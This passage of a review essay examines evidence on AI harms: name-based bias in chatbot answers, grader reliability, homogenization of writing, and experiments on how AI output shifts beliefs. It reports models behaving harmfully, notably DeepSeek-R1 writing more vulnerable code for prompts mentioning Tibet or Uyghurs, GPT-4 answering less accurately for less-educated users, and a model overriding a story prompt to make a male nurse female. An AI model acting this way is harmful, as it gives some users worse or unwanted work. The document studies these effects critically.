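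The percentages are also hard to interpret because the researchers counted a tie as half a pair for each side. A figure of 52.1% could mean a slight tilt in every chat, or it could mean that 90% of pairs were tied and women got the simpler answer in 71% of the rest. Readers can't tell which from the percentage alone, and the second would matter more to the people affected.

Not all of these differences are clearly harmful. A girl who asks for a story may like having a heroine. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that adapting to the user can be helpful, but point out that a name is an unreliable guide to who the user is. The argument against guessing from a name seems stronger for code and career advice, where a simpler answer may leave out something the user needed.

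### Whether people agree with the grader

All of these figures depend on GPT-4o's labels. To check them, the researchers recruited 454 people to rate pairs of answers to requests from public datasets, with about 50 pairs for each comparison and 40 or 50 raters for each pair. They calculated the correlation between the average human rating and GPT-4o's, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none.

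| What the raters judged | Correlation with the grader |
|---|---|
| Harmful gender stereotypes | 0.86 |
| Harmful stereotypes, Asian and white names | 0.75 |
| Harmful stereotypes, Black and white names | 0.67 |
| Harmful stereotypes, Hispanic and white names | 0.34 |
| Which answer is more technical | 0.67 |
| Which answer uses simpler language | 0.48 |

The gender result supports the main finding well, but the researchers deliberately included extreme pairs, on which agreement is easier to reach than on the nearly identical pairs that make up most traffic. The grader also tended to give more extreme ratings than people did. For example, it rated the difference between two short biographies of a book lover, one with "she" for Kimberly and one with "he" for James, at 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the human average was 0.10.

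The results on race are much less certain. With only 43 Hispanic–white pairs, the true correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.58. The team concluded that graders from other companies did not agree substantially better with people. This holds for gender, but on the Hispanic–white pairs Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model reached 0.69, twice GPT-4o's figure. The measured rate of stereotypes about Hispanic users may be low partly because GPT-4o was poor at recognising them. The correlation was also weak for simpler language, and the researchers present their list of small differences as a proof of concept.

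A name can carry associations with age, class, religion or a company as well as with race. When asked for a couplet, ChatGPT wrote about friendship for Meredith and about bananas for Chiquita. The grader rated this as almost certainly a harmful racial stereotype, although Chiquita is also a brand of bananas. Because names have these other associations, the study needed dozens of them for each group.

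### How later models score

OpenAI now runs a version of this test on new models. It uses more than 600 requests on which GPT-4o-mini had shown high rates of bias. The user introduces himself or herself by name, the model replies with a greeting, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o is still the grader. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports these scores, where lower is better:

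| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 |

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of the other two, so the four models show no clear trend. OpenAI reused the same requests and grader for the GPT-5.6 models.

Read as a proportion, 0.0112 is about 1.1%, more than ten times the 2024 ceiling for random chats. This doesn't show that the models have become worse, because OpenAI chose requests about ten times harder than ordinary traffic and only roughly corrects for this by dividing the result by ten. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often users encounter a stereotype.

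Even that comparison could miss biases in a newer model, because it uses requests that exposed an older model's biases. Similarly, the people who validated GPT-4o's ratings looked at answers from 2024 models.

Outside researchers have found name effects in newer models using measures that require no judgment about stereotypes. For example, Born and colleagues found salary gaps, which researchers can measure by comparing average salaries. A grader that compares answers for stereotypes could miss these gaps, so a model with a low stereotype rate can still advise men to ask for higher salaries than women.

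### Whether some users get worse answers

To look for quality disparities, Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate GPT-4o-mini's answers to 100,000 random requests on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity, using a scale from 1 to 5. The differences between men and women were all under 0.1%, and the largest between racial groups was 0.15%. None was statistically significant. They also cite a study by Morehouse and colleagues that found no significant difference in quality between cover letters GPT-4 wrote under different names.

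With a sample this large, the result is good evidence against a general gap in the quality GPT-4o can detect. But the figures are averages over all chats, so they could hide a gap in a single task. If answers were 5% worse for women in a task that made up 1% of requests, the overall average would fall by only 0.05%. The grader also had no answer key, so it could miss a gap in accuracy. If it makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it will rate a wrong answer as accurate.

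The quality ratings are also in some tension with the same study's finding that answers to female names tended to be simpler and answers to male names more detailed. The ratings reward both conciseness and completeness, so a shorter answer may gain on conciseness what it loses on completeness. Whether the user is worse off depends on what they needed.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), by Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara, tests models on multiple-choice questions preceded by a short description of the user. Because each question has a correct answer, researchers can compare accuracy across users without asking a model to judge the answers. According to Eloundou and colleagues' summary of the study, GPT-4 was less accurate when the description presented the user as less proficient in English or less educated.

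The two studies' findings are compatible. One changed a first name, while the other stated the user's education or command of English outright, which gives the model much more to react to. They also tested different models. Together they show that developers can infer little about disparities by education or language from finding no problem with gender and race, and that testing only names would miss those disparities.

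Multiple-choice accuracy is a narrow measure, however, because it doesn't show whether an explanation suits the person asking. Someone with little schooling who asks about a medicine may be better served by a plain explanation than a technical one, as long as the plain one is correct.

Dialect and language are harder to study with counterfactual pairs than names are. A researcher can change a name and leave the request as it is, but changing the dialect means rewriting the request, which may alter its meaning or make it harder to understand. Translation has the same problem, and a model may also answer factual questions less accurately in one language than in another. Nationality is easier to vary because a profile can state it.

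Keeping the request fixed also leaves out part of what users experience. People in different groups write differently and ask about different things, and Eloundou and colleagues note that their method can't detect biases that arise from this. If a model answers messages in nonstandard English less well, whatever name is attached, a name-swapping test won't find the disparity. Comparing real users' conversations would include this effect but mix it with differences in how hard their questions were.

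A model may also introduce a dialect that the user didn't use. One public request was for an answer in modern slang about a concrete mixer. ChatGPT's answer for a user named Jamaal used "be mixin'", a form associated with African American English, while its answer for Cole opened with "That's lit!" The request was the same, so the difference can't have come from how the user wrote. The researchers chose this pair as one of the most extreme, but human raters gave it only 0.35 on the study's scale from −1 to 1.

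### Less secure code when a prompt mentions Tibet

A disparity can also depend on whom the work is for. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model produced more vulnerable code when prompts contained topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

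CrowdStrike also used a counterfactual design, first giving models a plain programming task and then repeating it with added context, a politically sensitive term, or both (Uren, 2025). The Hacker News (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without these additions. When the prompt described it as a coding agent for an industrial control system based in Tibet, it wrote code with severe vulnerabilities in 27.2% of cases. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to less secure code. The faults included passwords or keys written into the program and unsafe handling of user input.

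News reports described the change as an increase of nearly 50%. The relative increase is 43%, and the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points, or about one more vulnerable program in every twelve.

This harm is partly visible in a single output, since a security expert could find the flaw in any one program. But the same model wrote flawed code in about a fifth of ordinary cases, so a flaw in software for a Tibetan organisation would look like an ordinary mistake. Researchers have to compare the two rates to see that such organisations get flawed code more often.

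The Tibet prompt adds both a place and an industrial control system to the plain prompt. Writing for industrial equipment might itself change how secure the code is. To isolate the effect of the place, the Tibet prompt should be compared with one that mentions the same control system somewhere else.

CrowdStrike does not think DeepSeek set out to produce insecure code. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply with Chinese content rules created negative associations with these terms as a side effect. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. One way to test it would be to compare versions of the model from before and after that training, as OpenAI did with reinforcement learning.

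### Testing many differences at once

Because answers are easy to collect, a researcher can test hundreds of differences and report the ones that stand out. If no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm over m independent tests at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^m. For 66 tasks, that chance is 97%, and the expected number of false alarms is about three. Testing all 66 tasks on six models, for gender and for three racial comparisons, would take 1,584 tests and produce an expected 79 false alarms even if names had no effect.

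The simplest remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so with m tests at a threshold of 0.05/m, the chance of any false positive is at most 0.05. This holds even if the tests are related, as they are when the same answers are both "simpler" and "more concise". Eloundou and colleagues applied this correction to their list of features.

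To keep the same statistical power under the stricter threshold, each of 66 tests needs about 2.3 times as many answers as it would if it were the only test. With 1,584 tests, each needs about 3.2 times as many. Collecting the extra answers is much easier with a model than with a group of volunteers.

Exploratory studies often use a looser rule that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are false. A researcher who accepts a rate of 5% and reports 40 differences should expect about two of them to be wrong. This rule is reasonable for listing differences to investigate, but not for claiming that a particular model has a particular bias.

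The DeepSeek study shows how much the number of tests can matter. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that the study combined 50 coding tasks with 121 configurations of trigger words and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 tests. Each configuration therefore had 250 answers. If the Tibet figure of 27.2% comes from a single configuration, it represents 68 vulnerable programs, while a rate of 19% would represent 47 or 48.

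On its own, the Tibet result falls slightly short of significance after a Bonferroni correction for 121 tests, which requires a gap of about 3.5 standard errors. The gap is about 3.3 standard errors if the 19% is known precisely, which would be convincing if this were the only configuration tested. With 121 configurations, the highest would reach about 25% by chance even if no trigger had any effect.

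This rough check may be too strict, because every configuration used the same 50 tasks and differences between the tasks largely cancel out. The pattern across several sensitive terms also supports CrowdStrike's finding, since chance alone would not concentrate the effect in politically related terms. A better test would pool all the sensitive terms and compare them with a pool of neutral terms, replacing 121 comparisons with one.

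Chance has probably exaggerated the largest of many measured gaps, so researchers who repeat the experiment will usually find a smaller one. They usually guard against this by looking for differences in one set of requests and testing them on another. For the Tibet prompt, that would mean writing new coding tasks, choosing the comparison in advance and running it once.

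## Comparing texts with one another to measure homogenization

Homogenization is a property of a whole collection of texts, so it can't be found by comparing two answers, as a bias linked to a user's name can. If 50 students in a writing class each hand in a story about a lighthouse keeper, the stories are alike, even if each is good and no student knows what the others wrote.

To measure homogenization, a researcher has to collect many texts written for the same task, choose a measure of similarity, and find another collection to compare them with. Most disagreements in this research are about the measure or the comparison.

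### Three measures, worked through on four texts

The most common measure is average pairwise similarity. A language model first turns each text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two texts with lists u and v, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (|u| × |v|),

where |u| is the square root of the sum of the squares of u's numbers. It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is close to 0 when they are unrelated. A collection of n texts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the measure is the average over all of them.

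Another approach is to measure a style feature, such as a text's length or the share of its words that are different, and calculate how much it varies across the collection:

variance = average of (x − mean of x)².

The third measure counts ideas. A person or a model grader assigns each text to one idea. If the ideas have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then

effective number of ideas = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

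The quantity in brackets is the Shannon entropy of the shares. The formula gives k when k ideas are equally common, and a value closer to 1 when one idea dominates.

Take these four texts:

1. Time is a river.
2. Time is a slow river.
3. Time is a river that never waits.
4. Time is a thief.

Real embeddings require a model, so this example represents each text more crudely, as a list with a 1 for every word the text contains and a 0 for every other word. Texts 1 and 4 have four words each and share three, so their similarity is 3/(√4 × √4) = 0.75. The average similarity over the six pairs is 0.72. The texts have 4, 5, 7 and 4 words, with a mean of 5, so the variance of length is (1 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 1.5. Three texts compare time to a river and one compares it to a thief, so the effective number of ideas is exp(0.562) = 1.75.

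Now suppose an editor shortens text 3 to "Time is a fast river" and later changes "thief" to "stream" in text 4.

| Measure | Original texts | After the first edit | After both edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise similarity | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Variance of length | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effective number of ideas | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1 |

The first edit makes the style more uniform without changing the ideas. The second removes an idea but doesn't change the other two measures. Real embeddings would register the second edit because they place "stream" close to "river".

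Embeddings do share another weakness with the word lists. Texts 1 and 4 express different ideas but have a similarity of 0.75, while texts 2 and 3, which are both about rivers, have a similarity of only 0.68. The shared words "Time is a" raise the similarity of every pair, and answers to the same request nearly always share something like this.

Comparing texts in pairs makes a sample look larger than it is. Fifty texts form 1,225 pairs, but each text appears in 49 of them, so the pairs are not independent. A safer test is to repeatedly shuffle whole texts between the two collections being compared and count how often the shuffled collections differ at least as much as the real ones.

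### Answers from one model and from many

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 requests from real chatbot users that had no single right answer, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They chose 100 of these, had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times, and reported 25 of the models in detail. Although the settings allowed a lot of randomness, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

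Responses from different models also resembled one another, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe phone cases. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a page about success and wealth. Someone who asks a second chatbot for a fresh idea may therefore get much the same idea.

In another test, the researchers pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each request, picked out the 50 most similar to one another and counted how many models had written them. If each model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model, but on average they came from about eight. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that this result should also be compared with the opposite extreme, where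 it makes no difference which model wrote an answer. The 50 answers would then be like a random draw, which would miss any given model about one time in eight and so include about 22 of the 25 models. The observed average is well below 22, and nobody has worked out what number 25 truly varied writers would produce.

### Choosing a fair baseline

Whether an average similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than this, whether people or models wrote them, because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the 0.1 to 0.2 range as only a reference for the scale.

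Schaeffer and colleagues propose a stricter baseline, the similarity of two answers to the same request that express different ideas. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they identified such pairs in two ways, by having a language model label the ideas and by clustering the answers' embeddings. The median similarity was 0.70 with the first method and 0.72 with the second, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs were above 0.8, two to three times that share, even with a sampling method designed to increase variety. Answering the same request therefore accounts for much of the measured similarity, but not all of it.

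The two teams also disagree about the study's best-known example. When Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers to "Write a metaphor about time", they saw two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and found a river in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. In the answers from the 43 original models, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%. One metaphor dominates and many others are rare, which is if anything more concentrated than two equal clusters would be. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it overstates how repetitive models are in general.

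The number of ideas measured also depends on how researchers treat answers that offer several. The effective number of metaphors was 6.23 across all 750 answers, 132 of which offered the user several metaphors, but only 1.86 across the 617 that gave only one. Either figure could be reported truthfully, depending on whether offering several metaphors in one answer counts as variety, which it probably should for a user who wants choices.

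Neither team compared the models with people. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that overuses it may be faithfully imitating its training data. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. Individual models did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the models' answers were significantly more alike than the people's. This is good evidence that models give less varied answers than people, at least on short exercises such as listing unusual uses for an object.

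### Experiments with writers

People choose among a model's suggestions, rewrite them or ignore them, and this could restore the variety. In an early and influential experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to get no AI help, the option of one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Another 600 people each rated six of the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

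Stories by writers with access to five ideas were rated 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (how suitable and publishable the story was) than stories by writers who worked alone. Writers who had scored as less creative on an earlier word-association test gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity from 0 to 100 by comparing its embedding with the average embedding of all other stories in the same group. Access to one idea raised a story's similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of stories by people working alone spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. A standard deviation would have been a better basis for comparison, because a range depends on the two most extreme stories and tends to widen as a sample grows.

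The similarity seems to come from writers anchoring on GPT-4's ideas. Stories in the AI groups were about 5% more similar to those ideas than the other stories were. Writers' ratings of their own stories didn't differ between the groups, and a writer couldn't have known from their own story that others were writing something similar. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower selection of stories.

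All the participants who used AI in the experiment had the same model and the same short task, which makes similar outputs more likely. Other experiments have varied the task. The meta-analysis *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) statistically combined 61 effects from 19 studies that compared people working with AI and people working without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at d = 0.334, meaning that AI use raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation. Publication bias, journals' preference for positive results, did not explain the effect.

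If similarity scores follow a normal curve, an effect of this size means that a randomly chosen score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 140 people per group. Doshi and Hauser had between 95 and 100 people per group, so a single experiment like theirs could easily miss an effect of average size, and a few null results would be only weak evidence against the pooled estimate.

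The effect was stronger when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, than in very open exercises, such as thinking of uses for a paperclip. Dolan reports that this is likely because people rely more on a model's predictable suggestions when a problem has tighter constraints. This is a little worrying because practical work is usually more like the transport problem.

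In some of the studies, participants' ideas were still more alike on a new task after they had stopped using AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat this finding as preliminary because few studies tested it. If further studies confirm it, counting only AI-assisted texts will understate the convergence, since some of it will be in texts that people write alone, perhaps including their messages to chatbots.

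### Public writing before and after ChatGPT

Experiments last minutes or hours. To find out whether writing in general has become more uniform, researchers compare public texts from before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The simplest comparison takes one average from each period, but that would credit ChatGPT with any change already under way. A better design fits a line to the months before the release and checks whether the later months depart from it:

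V(m) = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × onset + b₃ × post.

V(m) is the variance of style in month m. Time is measured from the start of the data, so b₁ is the trend before the release. Onset is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards, so b₂ is any sudden jump at the release. Post is 0 before the release and the time since the release afterwards, so b₃ is the change in slope.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) fitted this equation to 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 local news articles from the Patch network and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. They averaged the variances of five features, four describing the variety of a text's vocabulary and one describing how far apart grammatically linked words are. The study, which includes other experiments, covers more than 880,000 texts in total and appeared in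 *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026.

The variance fell after ChatGPT's release in all three sources. On Reddit, it had no clear trend before the release and did not change abruptly at that point, but it declined afterwards. In local news, it dropped sharply at the release and then declined slightly further, though the later decline was barely significant (p = 0.049). The variance among the abstracts had already been falling for years, and it fell nearly three times as fast after the release. A simple before-and-after comparison of the abstracts would have attributed this earlier trend to ChatGPT.

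The design rests on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued if ChatGPT had not appeared. Several other things could break it:

- Something else may have changed at about the same time, such as a forum's rules or a publisher's house style.
- Different people may be writing. If a research field attracts thousands of newcomers who follow a standard template, its abstracts will converge even if no individual changes their style.
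- Some texts may come entirely from machines. They would lower the variance without any person's writing becoming more like anyone else's.
- The measure may have a ceiling. The share of different words in a text can't exceed 1, so if all texts move toward richer vocabulary, the variance may shrink simply because there is less room above them. The averages of the five features did rise over the same period.

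To connect the decline more closely to AI, Sourati and colleagues estimated the share of machine-written texts each month and used a Granger test to check whether past AI use improved predictions of variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news articles. The Reddit result is weaker than it looks because the test used the previous 20 months of AI use to predict each month's variance, with only about two years of data after the release, and a model with so many terms can fit chance patterns.

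The detector that estimated AI use is another complication. It works best on texts that a machine wrote almost entirely, so it may miss people who use AI only to polish a draft. It also flags text that a language model can easily predict, so its output isn't fully independent of measures of style. Sourati and colleagues reply that they compared the amount of AI text with the variance of style rather than its average level, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

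Sourati and colleagues' rewriting experiment avoids most of these difficulties. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 revise them under neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". The originals and the revisions came from the same authors on the same topics, so changes in who was writing can't explain a difference. They report that revising reduced the variance by 21% to 50%, which is a reduction of about 11% to 29% in the standard deviation.

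The variance fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and source in the paper's main table. It rose by 23% in the other, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. The experiment assumes that every author accepts a full rewrite. Real users often keep some of their own sentences, so the effect on actual writing should be smaller.

### Favoured words in 34 languages

Another way to trace AI in public writing is to follow the words that models overuse. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language, all from 2020 and 2021, and compared its continuations with what the journalists had written. For each word, he calculated

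ln[(model count + ½) / (human count + ½)].

Adding 0.5 to each count prevents division by zero when the journalists never used a word. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones, which gives ln(5,180.5/16.5) = 5.75. Verbs with this meaning were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

Juzek then counted how often real news used the 20 words that the model overused most in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, and their frequency rose by an average of 15.1% across all 34. The frequency of words that the model and the journalists had used equally often fell by 4.5%. This comparison strengthens the before-and-after design, because many changes in the news would affect both groups of words.

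The gap doesn't establish the cause. The collection's mix of news sites changed from year to year, and the sentences aren't labeled by source, so Juzek couldn't correct for this. Some of the words were already rising slowly before 2022. Results also ranged from an increase of 88.9% in Romanian to a decrease of 33.2% in Persian. With 7.1 billion words of text, all these changes were statistically significant, including the decreases, so significance is of little help. When he followed 50 words per language instead of 20, the average increase was 9.9%.

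Favoured words can become more common without homogenizing writing. Suppose journalists introduce quotations with "say" 90% of the time and "emphasize" 10%. If the shares move to 80% and 20%, the effective number of verbs rises from 1.38 to 1.65. The writing becomes more uniform only if the favoured word replaces several others or spreads to writers who used to differ. Juzek mentions a study of English news that found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenization.

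Word preferences also differ between companies. GPT-4.1-mini's ranking of overused words correlated strongly with the ranking for Anthropic's Claude Haiku (0.85) but much less with the one for Google's Gemini (0.46). Public writing may therefore converge more when one company dominates the market. Such word counts can also detect a verbal habit spreading through one company's models.

### When the measures disagree

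*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The words became more varied, while the ideas became less varied, both within essays and between them. Controlled experiments in which some writers used AI produced the same result. Measuring only vocabulary would have suggested that AI makes writing more diverse.

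This is compatible with the fall in stylistic variance that Sourati and colleagues found. Essays can gain richer vocabulary and still become more alike if everyone's vocabulary becomes richer in the same way.

Both human and AI raters considered the newer essays more creative, because the more varied wording outweighed the more similar ideas. This was true even when they considered many essays together, so giving a grader a batch of texts isn't enough to find homogenization, and someone has to define the ideas and count them.

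Attempts to increase variety can also raise an embedding score without clearly adding ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts such as one telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Variety almost tripled by one embedding measure, and the most common idea became less dominant. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance, and the grader couldn't classify many of the answers. A company that tuned its model to improve an embedding score might get more varied phrasing but few new ideas.

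Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity is meaningful only once someone specifies which differences matter. To illustrate, he had Claude 3.5 Haiku write love stories about a nurse. By default the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man, and when a story opened with a nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes twisted the text to make the nurse female anyway. The stories could vary in setting, plot and vocabulary and still be uniform in this respect.

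### Whether sameness is a harm

Much writing benefits from being predictable. Readers of a scientific abstract want to find the method and the result quickly, and few would mind if abstracts had similar sentence structures. In the rewriting experiment by Sourati and colleagues, 87% of the revised texts scored above 0.95 in similarity to the original, which suggests that the models mostly kept the meaning. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of original and revised texts and judged nearly all of them to be very similar.

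AI writing help may matter most to people writing in a second language. Juzek cites a finding that words associated with AI spread more among scientists at universities in countries where English isn't the main language. Clear standard English may lead reviewers to judge these scientists' papers on their content instead of rejecting them for their grammar. A study that reports only lower variance would count this benefit as a loss.

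The case for harm is strongest where variety is useful in itself. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, concede that AI can make communication more efficient, but argue that groups solve problems better when their members think differently from one another. They also argue that models pull writing toward a style that is closer to how some people already write than to how others do, because training data over-represents English-speaking, wealthy populations.

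There is some evidence that AI revision shifts writing in one direction. In the same study as the rewriting experiment, Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict authors' traits from their writing, then applied them to AI-revised versions. The predictions became less accurate and leaned toward older, male and politically liberal authors. For instance, the classifiers labelled speeches by Republican members of Congress as Democratic more often after a model had revised them. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the method, since the classifiers were trained only on unrevised text. Losing these cues makes it harder for psychologists to recognise signs of depression in someone's writing, but it can also be a benefit, for example by making it harder for an employer to guess an applicant's age.

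Whether less variety is harmful also depends on how people use the texts. Suppose a company collects ideas and keeps only the best one. Without AI, the quality of ideas follows a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI raises the mean to 0.3 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.8. The best of ten ideas then has an expected quality of about 1.5 either way, but the best of a hundred is about 2.5 without AI and 2.3 with it. Although AI improves the average idea, it makes the best one worse when the company collects many more than ten, and the loss grows with the number of ideas.

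These numbers are invented, and the result depends on AI lowering the top of the range as well as raising the bottom. Doshi and Hauser's experiment suggests that the top needn't fall, since weaker writers improved and the most creative ones did about as well as before. But quality ratings of single stories don't capture the risk of having ideas that are too similar. If the hundred ideas are all variations on one proposal and that proposal is unworkable, the company has no alternative.

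None of these studies measured whether readers lost anything from more uniform writing. The experiments show that AI assistance makes texts more alike on average, and the public data are consistent with this happening outside the laboratory. Harm to readers, or to a society's supply of ideas, is still mostly inferred from theories about why diversity is valuable. Such harm is more plausible for brainstorming, fiction and political argument than for abstracts and business emails.

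## Laboratory experiments on repeated exposure, bias and belief

Comparing texts can show that AI output is slanted or uniform, but researchers have to study people to learn whether that output changes beliefs. In most laboratory experiments on this question, researchers randomly assign people to see different material, usually in a single session, and then ask everyone the same questions. Many researchers report the size of the effect as d, which is measured in standard deviations.

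### Stereotyped pictures of people at work

Experiments of this kind are older than chatbots. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) found that Google's image results for 45 occupations slightly exaggerated gender stereotypes and showed slightly too few women. For an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, about 45% of the people in the results would be women.

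To find out whether such results affect beliefs, they asked people what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people image results in which they had altered the share of women, had them pick a picture for a presentation, and repeated the question. Other questions, about things like the job's prestige, helped to disguise the purpose. In percentages, the answers fitted this equation:

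later estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × (first estimate) + 0.07 × (share of women in the images).

Results with 90% women instead of 10% therefore raised the later estimate by 5.6 percentage points. The imbalance in Google's real results, 45% instead of 50%, would lower it by only 0.35 points. The effect of 0.07 points per percentage point is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 0.02 to 0.12. Participants also gave the estimate immediately after seeing the images, when the effect was probably strongest.

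Kay and colleagues suggest the shifts might build up over years of searching. They cite cultivation theory, the theory that long exposure to television shapes what viewers believe about the real world. Their participants saw one set of results per occupation, so the experiment couldn't test whether the shifts build up.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, had people make many searches in a row. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished. One group searched Google for images of 22 occupations, and another searched Google News for text about them. Both groups uploaded a description of each occupation and rated which gender they associated with it, from −1 (female) to 1 (male). A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before rating the occupations.

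The images people uploaded were much more gendered than the texts, since a text can describe a doctor without mentioning gender. The image group's own gender associations, measured as distance from zero, were on average 0.06 stronger than those of each of the other groups. The text and control groups differed by only 0.001. The average difference of 0.06 is small, but the difference was much larger for some occupations. For example, the text group rated "model" at −0.32 and the image group rated it at −0.62.

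Participants gave these ratings right after each upload, so someone who had just chosen a picture of a woman may partly have been describing the picture. The researchers also gave an implicit association test, which measures how much faster people pair men with science and women with liberal arts than the reverse. Right after the searches, the image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group. It also scored 0.05 higher than the text group, but that difference could have been due to chance. Three days later, only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. Psychologists disagree about how reliable this test is, and Guilbeault and colleagues call the implicit results suggestive. The result after three days is weak evidence that repeated exposure has a lasting effect.

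### From a slight human bias to a larger one

Both of those studies used a search engine. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tracked a bias as it passed from people to an AI system and then to other people. The main experiment had three rounds.

In the first, 50 people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. They did this 100 times each. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

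In the second round, the researchers trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets of faces. It classified 65% of them as more sad, so the bias had grown from three percentage points to 15.

The network amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. If the answers were random except that 53% were "more sad", nothing in the faces would help to predict them, and the best strategy would be to say "more sad" every time. When the researchers trained a network on answers like these, it did that. When they trained one on accurate answers with the same 3-point bias, its bias stayed at 3 points. The real participants were right 63% of the time, which is between these extremes.

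In the third round, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and then another 300 with the AI. For each of those 300, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer 33% of the time. Their first answer was the more important measure, because it shows what they had learned and not just whether they deferred. The share of "more sad" first answers rose from 51% in the first of six blocks to 61% in the last. It averaged 56% over all the blocks, compared with 50% when they had worked alone (d = 0.84).

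The researchers repeated the third round with three more groups of 50, varying whose answers participants saw and what the researchers told them about the source.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 16.8% | 50.5% | 55.3% |
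| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% | 54.6% |
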